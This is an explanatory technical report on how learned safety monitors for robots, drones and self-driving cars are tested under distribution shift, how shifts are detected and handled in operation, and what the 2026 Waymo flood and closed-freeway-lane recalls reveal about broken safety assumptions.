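The monitor chose the right label for 92% of test images. Always answering "normal driving" would have been right for 60%, because 15 of the 25 sets had that label. But the training and test images came from a random 80:20 split of the same 25 sets, so every test image had a strength of haze and blur that the monitor had trained on. On average, about 20 of the 25 versions of each photograph were in the training data. The result is evidence that the monitor can recognise these degradations, but it doesn't show whether the monitor can handle new ones.

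Each label also applies to a whole set of images. If the sign reader misreads a quarter of the signs in a set, every image in that set is still labelled "normal driving". The monitor therefore learns to estimate how bad the viewing conditions are, and may not detect when the sign reader misreads a particular sign.

The method's main limit is that it covers only the degradations someone thought of. Haze and blur do not prepare a monitor for a sticker on a sign or snow covering half of it. Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that real degradation is often uneven across an image and that realistic use would probably need more factors. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and six factors at five strengths would turn the same photographs into 64 million images.

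A harder test would train a monitor on haze and test it on blur. The runway study does something similar by training its monitors only on clean images and testing them on degraded ones. It degrades the images in five ways, including fog, noise and blur, each at three strengths. This changes only the images, so a monitor that checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the permitted range cannot detect it.

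### Robot arms in new scenes and on new tasks

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors that assess a robot arm's movement before the arm carries it out. The arm's controller proposes 16 commands, or about a second of motion, and a video model inside the controller generates images of the likely result. A small network called Safe-Guard estimates the risk of a hazard, such as a collision or a dropped object, from these images, the current camera views, the arm's position and the commands. If the risk is too high, the arm retreats. The training labels come from carrying out each movement, mostly in simulation, and recording what happened.

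The team also built versions of earlier monitors and trained them on the same data. One is based on SAFE, a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. SAFE predicts failure from the controller's internal activity. Another is based on ContactGuard, which predicts the outcome with a separate world model.

Shan and colleagues report the share of hazards detected and the balanced accuracy, which averages that share with the share of safe movements accepted. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from those two figures. Each cell gives the share of hazards missed, then the share of safe movements that caused an alarm.

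| Test | Safe-Guard | ContactGuard-style | SAFE-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes of the training tasks | 16% / 5% | 27% / 5% | 38% / 4% |
| One of 13 tasks left out of training at a time | 31% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 50% / 9% |
| Four unseen tasks | 37% / 8% | 48% / 11% | 55% / 12% |
| Movements proposed by the controller itself, in new scenes | 26% / 3% | 34% / 6% | 44% / 8% |

On unseen tasks, Safe-Guard's miss rate was more than double its rate in new scenes of familiar tasks, and the SAFE-style detector missed more than half of the hazards. Missed hazards and false alarms both increased for every monitor, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain the decline. The results are not conclusive about SAFE itself, because the rebuilt version predicted physical hazards instead of failed tasks and ran on a different kind of controller.

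The unseen tasks, such as lifting a pot or putting bottles in a bin, were also new only to the monitors. The controller had learned from demonstrations of them, and Safe-Guard relies on the controller's video model. A task new to both the monitor and the controller would probably be harder.

A test with a high share of hazards makes alarms look more reliable than they will be in use, as the last row of the table shows. There, only 96 of the 1,600 movements that the controller proposed were hazardous. Safe-Guard raised about 71 correct alarms and 51 false ones, so nearly six in ten were right, compared with three in ten for the SAFE-style detector. In the first test, where 30% of movements were hazardous, almost nine in ten of Safe-Guard's alarms were right.

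The researchers also removed one type of hazard at a time from the training data. Safe-Guard detected an average of 61% of hazards of the missing type, compared with 52% for the ContactGuard-style monitor. Safe-Guard detected 78% of collisions with the table after learning from collisions with objects. But it detected only 44% of objects slipping gradually out of the gripper after learning from objects that the gripper released too early.

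The test of the whole system used another version of Safe-Guard, trained from scratch. On familiar tasks in new scenes, hazards occurred in 27.0% of runs without a monitor and 10.8% of runs with Safe-Guard. On the unseen tasks, the rate fell from 29.8% to 17.3%. Safe-Guard therefore reduced hazardous runs by about 60% on familiar tasks and 42% on unseen ones.

In a smaller test of the original version, hazards occurred in 27.5% of the arm's runs without a monitor, 25.0% when movements were rejected at random, and 10.0% when Safe-Guard rejected the same share of movements. So Safe-Guard's benefit came mostly from choosing the right movements to reject. Even with a perfect detector, hazards occurred in 3.8% of runs. The arm also completed slightly more tasks with Safe-Guard than without it.

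The general-purpose AI models tested for comparison had not been trained on these hazard data. On 300 questions, mostly about familiar tasks, the original Safe-Guard had a balanced accuracy of 96%, while OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra reached 81% after receiving the generated images, written rules and three labelled examples. On 200 movements from the unseen tasks, Safe-Guard scored 77% and GPT-6-Astra 74%. GPT-6-Astra detected 43 of the 57 hazards there and Safe-Guard 36, but GPT-6-Astra raised false alarms on 27% of safe movements, compared with 9% for Safe-Guard. Much of Safe-Guard's lead on familiar tasks seems to have come from training on them. The general-purpose models were still too slow to replace it, typically taking 21 to 48 seconds per answer, while Safe-Guard needs about 0.03 seconds.

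### A walking robot on new maps

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles. A learned controller proposes a speed and a turning rate. A safety filter then calculates whether the robot could still brake to a halt without a collision, checking 120 laser measurements at 20 moments over the next four seconds. If not, the filter changes the command as little as possible. The filter is a fixed formula, so the experiment tests how it works with a learned controller.

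The controller learned on five maps with the filter on. After training, it reached its goal on those maps in 95.1% of runs with the filter off and 99.7% with it on. Cinun and Hu then tested the robot on three new maps, always with the filter on. A failure is a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall, and a timeout is a run in which the robot does not reach its goal in time.

| Map | What changed | Success | Timeout | Failure |
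|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training maps | Nothing | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Low shift | More obstacles, start and goal swapped | 98.8% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Medium shift | Narrower passages | 88.6% | 0% | 11.4% |
| High shift | New obstacle sizes, a square obstacle, tighter gaps | 61.4% | 0% | 38.6% |

There are no results for the new maps with the filter off, so it is unclear how many crashes the filter prevented there. The new maps are also harder, not just unfamiliar, because tighter gaps leave a robot less room for error. To separate the two effects, testers could train a second robot on the high-shift map. If it also crashed often, the map would be difficult even for a robot trained on it. Each level of shift has only one map, so the 500 runs per level are repeated attempts at a single layout.

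Other methods changed rank from map to map. Cinun and Hu compared SAFTER with a filter that uses the same safety conditions but solves for the action by numerical optimisation. That filter failed less often than SAFTER on the low-shift map (0.6%) and the high-shift map (32.6%), but more often on the medium-shift map (25.0%). Another method, SEA-Nav, succeeded in 93.8% of runs on the low-shift map, 50.6% on the medium-shift map and none on the high-shift map, so its result under a mild shift did not indicate how badly it would do under a severe one.

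In another comparison, the version with the higher success rate on the low-shift map also crashed more, which is why testers should report timeouts separately. SAFTER normally penalises the controller during training whenever the filter has to correct it. Removing this penalty reduced failures on the low-shift map from 1.2% to 0.2%, but success also fell, from 98.8% to 95.6%, because the robot ran out of time in 4.2% of runs. On the high-shift map, removing the penalty reduced failures from 38.6% to 20.6%.

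SAFTER's success rate fell by 38 percentage points from the training maps to the high-shift map. The balanced accuracy of Safe-Guard, in the version trained from scratch, fell by 16 points, from 92.1% in new scenes to 75.9% on unseen tasks. These drops don't show which system is more robust, because guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, while success rate can fall to zero. A monitor can also have a small drop because its accuracy was low to begin with. Shan and colleagues tested a monitor that learns only from safe examples, based on *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*. Its balanced accuracy fell by 7 points, but it started at 63.8%, not far above guessing.

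### Allowing for errors in learned probabilities

A learned probability can be wrong even if nothing has changed, simply because the data contain too few examples. Suppose a vehicle waited beside a runway 30 times in the training data and drove onto it three times. A plain model sets the probability at 10%. Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, use a range instead. It starts out wide, for example from 1% to 99%, and both ends move towards the observed frequency:

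new end = (n × old end + k) / (n + N)

N is the number of times the vehicle waited, k is the number of times it drove onto the runway, and n is the weight given to the old range, measured in observations. With n = 5, the range becomes 9% to 23%. If the vehicle had driven onto the runway 300 times in 3,000 waits, the range would be 10.0% to 10.1%.

These ranges go into an interval hidden Markov model, which describes a system that moves between states with uncertain probabilities while the monitor receives only noisy observations. The monitor calculates the highest risk possible for any probabilities within the ranges. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, its risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor that uses the exact values.

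In a simulation of two robots that had to avoid each other, a plain hidden Markov model underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, and the interval version in almost none. Averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1, the plain monitor missed 76.1% of dangers and the interval monitor 70.6%, while false alarms rose from 17.1% to 21.4%. (The miss rates are high because the average includes thresholds at which hardly any monitor would raise an alarm.)

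The interval monitor also performed close to the ideal one in a simulated landing with vehicles on the ground. It missed 71.3% of dangers and had a false alarm rate of 17.4%, compared with 72.5% and 16.4% for the ideal monitor. A monitor based on conformal prediction missed only 38.3% of dangers, but it raised false alarms in 50.3% of safe cases. Skurka and colleagues suggest that it did badly because its designers intended it for systems without random behaviour.

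The method worked less well on larger problems. In a landing model with 10,760 states, every monitor's risk estimates were far from the ideal, and learning a model twice that size did not finish within 12 hours. The guarantee that the ranges converge on the true probabilities does not hold if the learner lacks some of the variables that determine the system's behaviour. In one such test, on a game of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor sometimes missed more than the ideal monitor did.

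All these tests used the same simulated systems that had produced the training data, so they do not measure the effect of a shift. If vehicles at another airport drive onto the runway 30% of the time, a range of 10.0% to 10.1% estimated from the first airport excludes the true rate, and more data from the first airport would only narrow the range.

### Simulated and real shifts

In simulation, testers can change one condition at a time, cause crashes without hurting anyone and know which cases were dangerous. But a simulated shift includes only the changes the tester put into it. For example, adding fog to a stored photograph does not change how the aircraft flies. In a real landing, one wrong estimate can also alter the approach, which changes every later image.

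Cinun and Hu tested SAFTER on a real four-legged robot in two obstacle layouts. The robot reached the goal in 22 of 30 runs on the first and 23 of 30 on the second, success rates between those SAFTER achieved on the medium-shift and high-shift maps. With only 30 runs per layout, 22 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 54% to 88%. The best rival on the first layout succeeded 19 times, too small a difference to show which is better, but it failed all 30 runs on the second. The trials included real sensor noise and real contact with the floor, but they don't show how much each contributed to the failures.

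Shan and colleagues staged 60 hazardous situations for a real robot arm. Hazards occurred in 43 runs without a monitor, 19 with a collision check based on a depth camera, and 6 with the learned monitor Safe-Guard. In 60 further runs without obstacles, Safe-Guard raised three false alarms. It only slightly reduced success on ordinary tasks, from 75.5% of runs to 74.0%. Before these trials, the team had adapted Safe-Guard using 258 examples from the real arm, whose labels a person had checked. This is good evidence that a small amount of real data can make such a monitor useful, but it does not establish that a monitor trained only in simulation would work on a real robot.

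## Detecting a shift in operation and responding to it

Tests before deployment cover only the conditions that testers thought of and could create. Once the system is in use, it has to detect when conditions have changed, and its response must not create a new danger.

### What a monitor can watch

The most common approach is to look for unusual inputs. An out-of-distribution detector measures how far a new input lies from the training data, for example by comparing their latent representations. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a European car's traffic-sign recognition system to show that inputs can cause trouble for different reasons. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain, so the makers never claimed the system could handle it. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the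 training images may contain too few examples of it. The system may also fail on a sign that was in the training images because the training process did not learn it. A detector that compares inputs with the training data can catch the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but it has no basis for flagging a sign that was in the training images.

A monitor can also compare predicted and observed motion, as the drone did when it climbed away from the fan. This can reveal a change that no camera shows, but only after the system starts moving under the new conditions. For example, a car's motion provides little information about the road's grip until the car brakes, accelerates or steers.

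Disagreement among several models can give an earlier warning, because a robot can compare their predictions before it acts. Models trained on the same data tend to agree where examples were plentiful and differ where they have to extrapolate. However, they can also all make the same mistake, as they did in Cao and Bansal's simulated slippery zone.

### Checking each assumption

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose monitoring the assumptions behind a safety proof directly. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the sea floor and must neither lose the pipeline nor hit an obstacle. The proof relies on assumptions such as these:

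- A1: the vehicle's true state is one that the proof covers.
- A2: the vehicle moves as its model predicts, within an error bound.
- A3: the error in the measured distance to an obstacle is bounded.
- A4: the errors in the measured distance and direction of the pipeline are bounded.
- A5: the detector misses no obstacles.
- A6: the detector reports no obstacles that do not exist.

A1, A2 and A4 always matter. While the detector reports no obstacle, A5 matters too, but A3 and A6 do not. Once it reports one, A3 and A6 matter and A5 does not. The proof therefore applies if

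(no obstacle reported, and A1, A2, A4 and A5 hold) or (obstacle reported, and A1, A2, A3, A4 and A6 hold)

The formula printed in the paper has A5 and A6 the other way round, which conflicts with its own explanation.

A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds. If four assumptions matter at the moment, each with a probability of 95%, and they are independent, then all four hold with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If they are not independent, for example because murky water can make a sonar miss obstacles and misjudge distances at the same time, the probability could be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

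*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proves limits on the error of such combined estimates. Each monitor must be calibrated, so that when it reports 90% confidence, its assumption holds about 90% of the time. The combined confidence tracks safety only if the verified model also accounts for most safe behaviour and breaking the assumptions usually leads to failure. If many violations are harmless, the combined confidence will often be low when the system is safe. For instance, a current that pushes the vehicle away from an obstacle violates A2 but makes a collision less likely.

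### Unusual without being unsafe, and the reverse

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested failure detectors on simulated robots that had to close a box. The controller still succeeded in 41% of runs with box sizes it had not been trained on. Three detectors that looked for unfamiliar observations raised an alarm in every one of these runs, so they caught all the failures but also flagged all the successes.

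An input can also look normal when the situation is dangerous. Hodge and colleagues list, as one cause of shift, software that expects a temperature in Celsius but receives it in Fahrenheit. At −1°C, the sensor reports 30, which the software treats as 30°C. That is an ordinary temperature for a hot day, so the reading looks normal, but a car that uses it to judge the risk of ice will drive too fast.

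Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, tracks the robot's actions. The robot's controller plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. At each planning step, the first part of Sentinel samples many possible plans and measures how much the distribution of the overlapping actions has changed since the previous step. It adds up the changes over a run and raises an alarm if the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs. With the unfamiliar boxes, it detected 99% of failures and flagged 7% of successes.

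A robot can put an object in the wrong place without changing its plans, so this check can miss the error. In tests where most failures were of this kind, the check detected only 44% of them. Sentinel therefore also sends video of the run to a general-purpose AI model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. The two checks together detected 93%.

In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failed runs and wrongly flagged one of ten successful ones. Detecting ten out of ten failures is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. The AI model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled but is far too slow to prevent a collision. Agia acknowledges that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and is not designed to predict them.

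### Why no detector can catch every shift

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data when its training data contain none. They call the task learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best detector of its type as the amount of training data grows. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

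Learning to detect unfamiliar data is provably impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. For example, the same image could show either wet asphalt or black ice. Whether a monitor should flag it as unfamiliar depends on how often each surface produces such images, and training data from wet asphalt alone don't show how often ice does.

Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from ordinary fully connected neural networks, the task is learnable across all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of images, but that number is too large for this to help in practice.

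The theorems rule out a detector that works for every shift, but a detector can still work well for particular shifts. Fang and colleagues identify conditions that favour detection, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that different situations need different algorithms. A designer therefore has to state which shifts a detector is meant to catch and test it on those.

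### A filter that avoids what its world model does not know

A latent safety filter can fail where its world model lacks data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* illustrates this with a simulated car that must keep out of two areas. For one of these areas, the training data contain no run that enters it. When the world model simulates the car driving into that area, the car's predicted position suddenly jumps to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction will allow the manoeuvre.

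Checking whether the imagined outcome looks unusual would not help, because it resembles ordinary training data. The paper's filter, UNISafe, therefore checks the step that led to the outcome, which consists of the current latent and the proposed action. Several neural networks with different starting weights each predict a probability distribution for the next latent. UNISafe measures their disagreement as

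u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

H is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is 0, even though the outcome is noisy. If each network predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, the average distribution is wide and u is large. u therefore reflects gaps in what the networks have learned rather than ordinary randomness in the outcome.

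Conformal prediction sets a limit ε on u, using familiar runs that played no part in training. The filter then treats any step above the limit as a failure by replacing the usual margin to failure, ℓ(z), with

min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. With κ = 1 and ε = 1, a step with u = 1.4 gets a margin of at most −0.4, however safe its imagined outcome looks. The rest of the safety calculation stays the same, so the fallback also steers away in advance from steps on which the networks disagree too much.

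In one test with the simulated car, the training data consisted of 1,000 safe runs that never entered the forbidden zone. The filter correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the limit ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it identified to 43%.

A harder simulation used a robot arm with two cameras. The arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter ran from 1,000 starting positions:

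| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without a check for ignorance | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating ignorance from noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The version in the last row failed slightly less often than the standard one, but it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Separating ignorance from noise therefore mainly helped the robot complete its task.

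In the hardware test, the arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The team trained the filter on 720 runs, 90 of which had ended in failure. A person steered the arm by remote control, and the filter let through careful tilting and pulling but corrected erratic movements. When the team replayed 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed, it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter that does not check for model uncertainty.

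The statistical guarantee covers much less than these results, because it limits how often the filter flags familiar steps, not how often the tower falls. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe situation and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. UNISafe is therefore better suited to preventing a robot's own actions from leading it into unfamiliar situations than to handling a sudden change in its surroundings.

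### Late alarms and false alarms

A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can slow by 6 metres per second every second needs 18.75 metres to brake. If the monitor takes one second to detect a problem, the car travels another 15 metres before braking, so it needs 33.75 metres to stop. With an obstacle 18.75 metres away, it would have only 3.75 metres left for braking and would hit the obstacle at about 13.4 metres per second. To stop in time with the same delay, it would have to be travelling at no more than about 10.2 metres per second.

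Detectors often need time to avoid false alarms. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to try to tell recent data from older data. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than chance. A running score starts at 1 and is multiplied by about 1.46 for each correct answer and 0.54 for each wrong one. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 100. Without a shift, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%, but even a network that is always right needs 13 answers to reach that score. In a simulation of a taxiing aircraft with a degrading camera, the alarm came after 15 iterations on average, compared with 38 for an earlier method. That may be fast enough when a camera fails slowly, but too slow for a sudden hazard such as a patch of ice.

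Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when shifts are rare. Suppose a shift occurs in 1 hour of operation in every 1,000. The detector catches 95% of shifts and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. In 100,000 hours:

- 100 hours contain a shift, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 hours are normal, and the detector raises a false alarm in 999 of them.

Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 9%. Detecting every shift would barely change this figure. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of real alarms to 49%, but that usually means either requiring stronger evidence, which misses more shifts, or waiting for more evidence, which delays the alarm.

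### Slowing down, going back or handing over

Hodge and colleagues recommend planning before deployment how to respond to an alert, including what to do immediately, how to assess the alert and how to fix its cause. When nine alarms in ten are false, the system should be able to repeat the immediate response often without disrupting its operation too much.

Slowing down is often a good first step. At 7.5 metres per second, the car from the previous example needs only 4.7 metres to brake. But slowing down is not always safer. A fixed-wing aircraft needs speed to stay in the air, and another driver may run into the back of a car that slows sharply on a motorway.

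A system can also return to familiar conditions, as UNISafe's fallback tries to do. This works only if there is a safe way back and the old conditions are still safe. The drone could climb out of the fan's airflow, but moving a car elsewhere does not fix its worn brakes.

Handing over to a person assumes that someone is available, alert and able to act in time. If a driver needs five seconds to take control, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 75 metres in that time. Handover is easier for robots that work slowly under supervision. The monitor in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and checks for unfamiliar states and likely failures. To reduce false alarms about failures, it alerts a person only if it has flagged at least five of the last ten states. The person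 then watches and decides whether to step in.

The monitor learns what failure looks like from the moments just before people intervened, so the robot doesn't need to fail to provide examples. Between rounds of work, the team retrained the monitor and the robot's controller on the new data. On a real coffee-pod packing task, the robot and its human helper succeeded in 83.5% of runs in the second round and 92.5% in the third. With an earlier method and the same number of interventions, the figures were 50.9% and 57.5%. This kind of training depends on people noticing danger. If they miss a hazard and let the robot continue, those moments will enter the training data as normal operation.

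The right repair depends on what has changed. Hindy and colleagues run one monitor on the aircraft's camera images and another on the network's estimates of the aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway's centreline. At a new airport, both the images and the estimates change, and the remedy is to collect data there and retrain. A degraded camera should change only the images and needs to be replaced. But if the poor images also distort the estimates, the fault would look like a new airport.

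### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop can itself be dangerous. Vehicles in service have sometimes made matters worse by stopping, and a humanoid robot that loses power falls over, so its emergency stop has to be a controlled movement into a stable position. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate whether such a stop would succeed from the robot's present state. A stop succeeds if the robot reaches a standing pose within a time limit without falling, colliding or exceeding its joint limits.

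They used a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, whose task was to pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it elsewhere and put it down. To label a state, they started a simulation from it and triggered the stop. The stopping controller had learned to reach the standing pose but did not account for nearby objects. The risk was generally low while the robot was walking, but rose sharply when it was picking up or putting down the object, because its arms could hit something on their way to the standing pose.

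In evenly spaced samples from this ordinary work, stopping failed from about 28% of states, so false alarms are dangerous. If the robot had the detector from the earlier example and stopped immediately at every alarm, about 280 of the 999 false alarms would end in a collision or a fall, assuming they came at random moments. That is almost three times the number of real shifts the detector would catch.

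Shifts can also make the stopping monitor less reliable. When the researchers increased the friction in the simulation, the share of unsafe states it recognised dropped from 88.8% to 74.7%. With more friction, the humanoid's feet could no longer slip a little during a sudden stop, so its momentum tipped it over. Changes to joint damping and the strength of the motor control made almost no difference.

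In a test on five new runs recorded on the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but also flagged 30% of safe ones. The labels again came from simulated stops, so the test does not show how often the real robot would have fallen. Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can meet the requirements of SIL 2, a level in industrial safety standards, because its most cautious setting recognised more than 99% of unsafe states in simulation. This conclusion is too strong, because the monitor also flagged 38% of safe states at that setting, and the friction test shows how much its detection rate can fall when conditions change.

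If a robot cannot stop safely from its current state, Sun and colleagues suggest a recovery movement that first brings it back to a state from which it can. A robot leaning over a cart, for example, might draw back its arms before it straightens up.

### Updating the monitor after every run

The monitor itself can also adapt. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, update a failure monitor after every run of a robot arm. The arm's controller is a vision-language-action model, and the monitor predicts failure from its internal activity. Most of the monitor's neural network stays fixed. Only its last layer, a list of weights θ, changes, and the update chooses the θ that minimises

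Σₖ (ρ^(e−k) / nₖ) Σ (yₖ − θ·z)² + a‖θ − θ₀‖² + δ‖θ‖²

The first sum covers all runs k up to the latest run, e, and the second covers the nₖ moments in run k at which the monitor computed a score. z is the output of the fixed part of the network at such a moment, and yₖ is 1 if run k failed and 0 if it succeeded. With ρ = 0.999, old runs lose influence slowly. The term containing a keeps θ close to the original weights θ₀ while there are few outcomes to learn from, and δ is a small stabilising constant. The alarm threshold also adapts, but only after successful runs, because only those runs can produce false alarms.

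Jadhav and colleagues measured how often a failed run received a higher peak score than a successful run of the same task. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. In simulations with changes in lighting, objects, camera position and wear, updating raised this rate by 0.02 to 0.05 on four of five test suites and made no clear difference on the fifth.

They also replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms with four different controllers, switching to another task or version of the controller without signalling the change to the monitor. After the switch, the unchanged monitor scored 0.54 and the updated one 0.66. A monitor that received a signal at the switch and started again from scratch scored 0.61. The updated and unchanged monitors both scored 0.53 over the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 the updated one scored 0.71 and the unchanged one 0.51.

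These gains are real, but with a score of 0.66 the monitor still ranks about one pair in three in the wrong order. Before the switch, when nothing had changed, the updated monitor did worse than the unchanged one, scoring 0.56 against 0.62. In simulation, false alarms stayed close to the 10% target when only one condition changed, but rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together.

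The method requires the outcome of each run. In the replayed runs, reversing a fifth of the outcomes lowered the score by 0.036, and withholding half of them lowered it by 0.060, about half of the total gain. When an alarm stops the robot, nobody learns whether the run would have failed. Jadhav and colleagues simulated this by stopping half of the runs that caused an alarm, and found little effect. They have not yet tested the method on a robot in operation.

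Having too few failures to learn from could be a bigger problem. The simulated robots failed in 12% to 26% of runs even under normal conditions, but a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 94% chance of completing 60 runs without a failure. If every outcome is a success, each update pulls the scores towards zero for whatever the robot encounters, and the monitor learns nothing about what failure looks like under the new conditions. When Jadhav and colleagues fitted the last layer to about 30 outcomes from a single condition, the resulting monitor ranked failures less well than the unchanged one on four of the five test suites.

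### What to revalidate after an update

Updating a monitor changes its scores, so the old calibration runs need rescoring and the threshold needs resetting. The old tests need to be run again alongside any new ones, because a monitor that has adapted to winter may have become worse in summer. Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to verify a learned component before it goes into service, using data that its developers did not train it on.

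Updating one part of a system can affect parts that nobody has changed. If developers retrain the encoder of a latent safety filter, the same camera image produces a different latent, so they also have to retrain the safety value and the networks that measure ignorance. A new task controller can take a humanoid into poses from which nobody has simulated a stop. The monitor may also need retraining, since it may rely on the controller's internal activity, which no longer has the same meaning.

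The record of past operation must also be reassessed when a monitor is updated. Failure-free runs count as cumulative evidence only while the failure probability stays the same, and a monitor that changes after every run completes only one run per version. An assessor would have to judge the updating procedure instead, including how much it can change the weights and what triggers a return to an earlier version. Updating in rounds, as Liu and colleagues do, at least leaves time to test each new version before it goes into service.

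## Examining failures in service

Public reports on failures seldom specify whether the check that failed was learned or written by hand. The incidents below therefore illustrate how safety assumptions fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often learned monitors fail. Two of them, a Moon landing and a helicopter flight on Mars, involved conventional software and violated the same kinds of assumption.

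### How to read an incident

Most reports describe what happened and what the company changed afterwards. To find the broken assumption, a reader can ask:

1. What was new about the conditions, compared with those in which engineers designed and tested the system?
2. Which check should have caught the danger?
3. What did that check take for granted?
4. What did the fallback do?
5. Does the repair remove the assumption, or only add one more case that the system can handle?

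To answer the last question, it helps to change one detail of the incident and ask whether the repaired system would cope.

In May 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled about 3,800 cars after one of them drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect. On faster roads, a car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. The failed assumption was that slowing down was enough. Better flood detection would not have fixed this defect, because the car had already detected the water.

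NHTSA recorded that Waymo's interim repair tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps. These changes keep cars away from floods that a forecast or a map can predict. But if a water main burst on a sunny day, neither change would help, and the car would again rely on a response that had already failed.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's main problem in 2026 was with closed freeway lanes. Freeways were a fairly new context for the service, which gave its first public freeway rides in November 2025 (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). The spring events below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describe the report that Waymo filed in the autumn.

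| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars. |
| 16–29 June | The cars receive new software. Freeway driving resumes from 25 June. |
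| 1 October–6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight more times. |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed for construction. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, which cover 4,488 cars. |

Nobody reported a collision or injury from any of these entries.

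Waymo said that in the May entries the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better perception could correct the first fault but not the second, because a car may recognise a row of cones and still drive between them to avoid something else. The recall report does not break down the seven cars by cause.

In June, Waymo addressed both. The new software recognised construction zones better and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Outside the car, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered a closure.

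A list of planned closures helps only with the closures on it, not with an emergency closure that nobody has entered. Slowing down in construction zones is a more general fix, because it doesn't assume that the car will always recognise a closure before driving into it. But the car still has to suspect that it is in a construction zone, and it will keep its speed if it mistakes the closed lane for an open one.

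### What the first repair left open

The second recall concerns, at least in part, a problem that the first did not fix. In May, cars drove between cones into lanes under construction, and in November they entered coned-off construction lanes again. A spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the latest incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions for the May events. The November recall is also broader, as it covers closed freeway lanes in general and includes Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth.

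Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV dated an entry by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, the day before the software update. Waymo's recall report dates an entry by three cars to 9 November, three days after the update. These may be two events or one event with conflicting dates. If the 9 November date is right, the update did not prevent another entry of the kind it was meant to make less likely.

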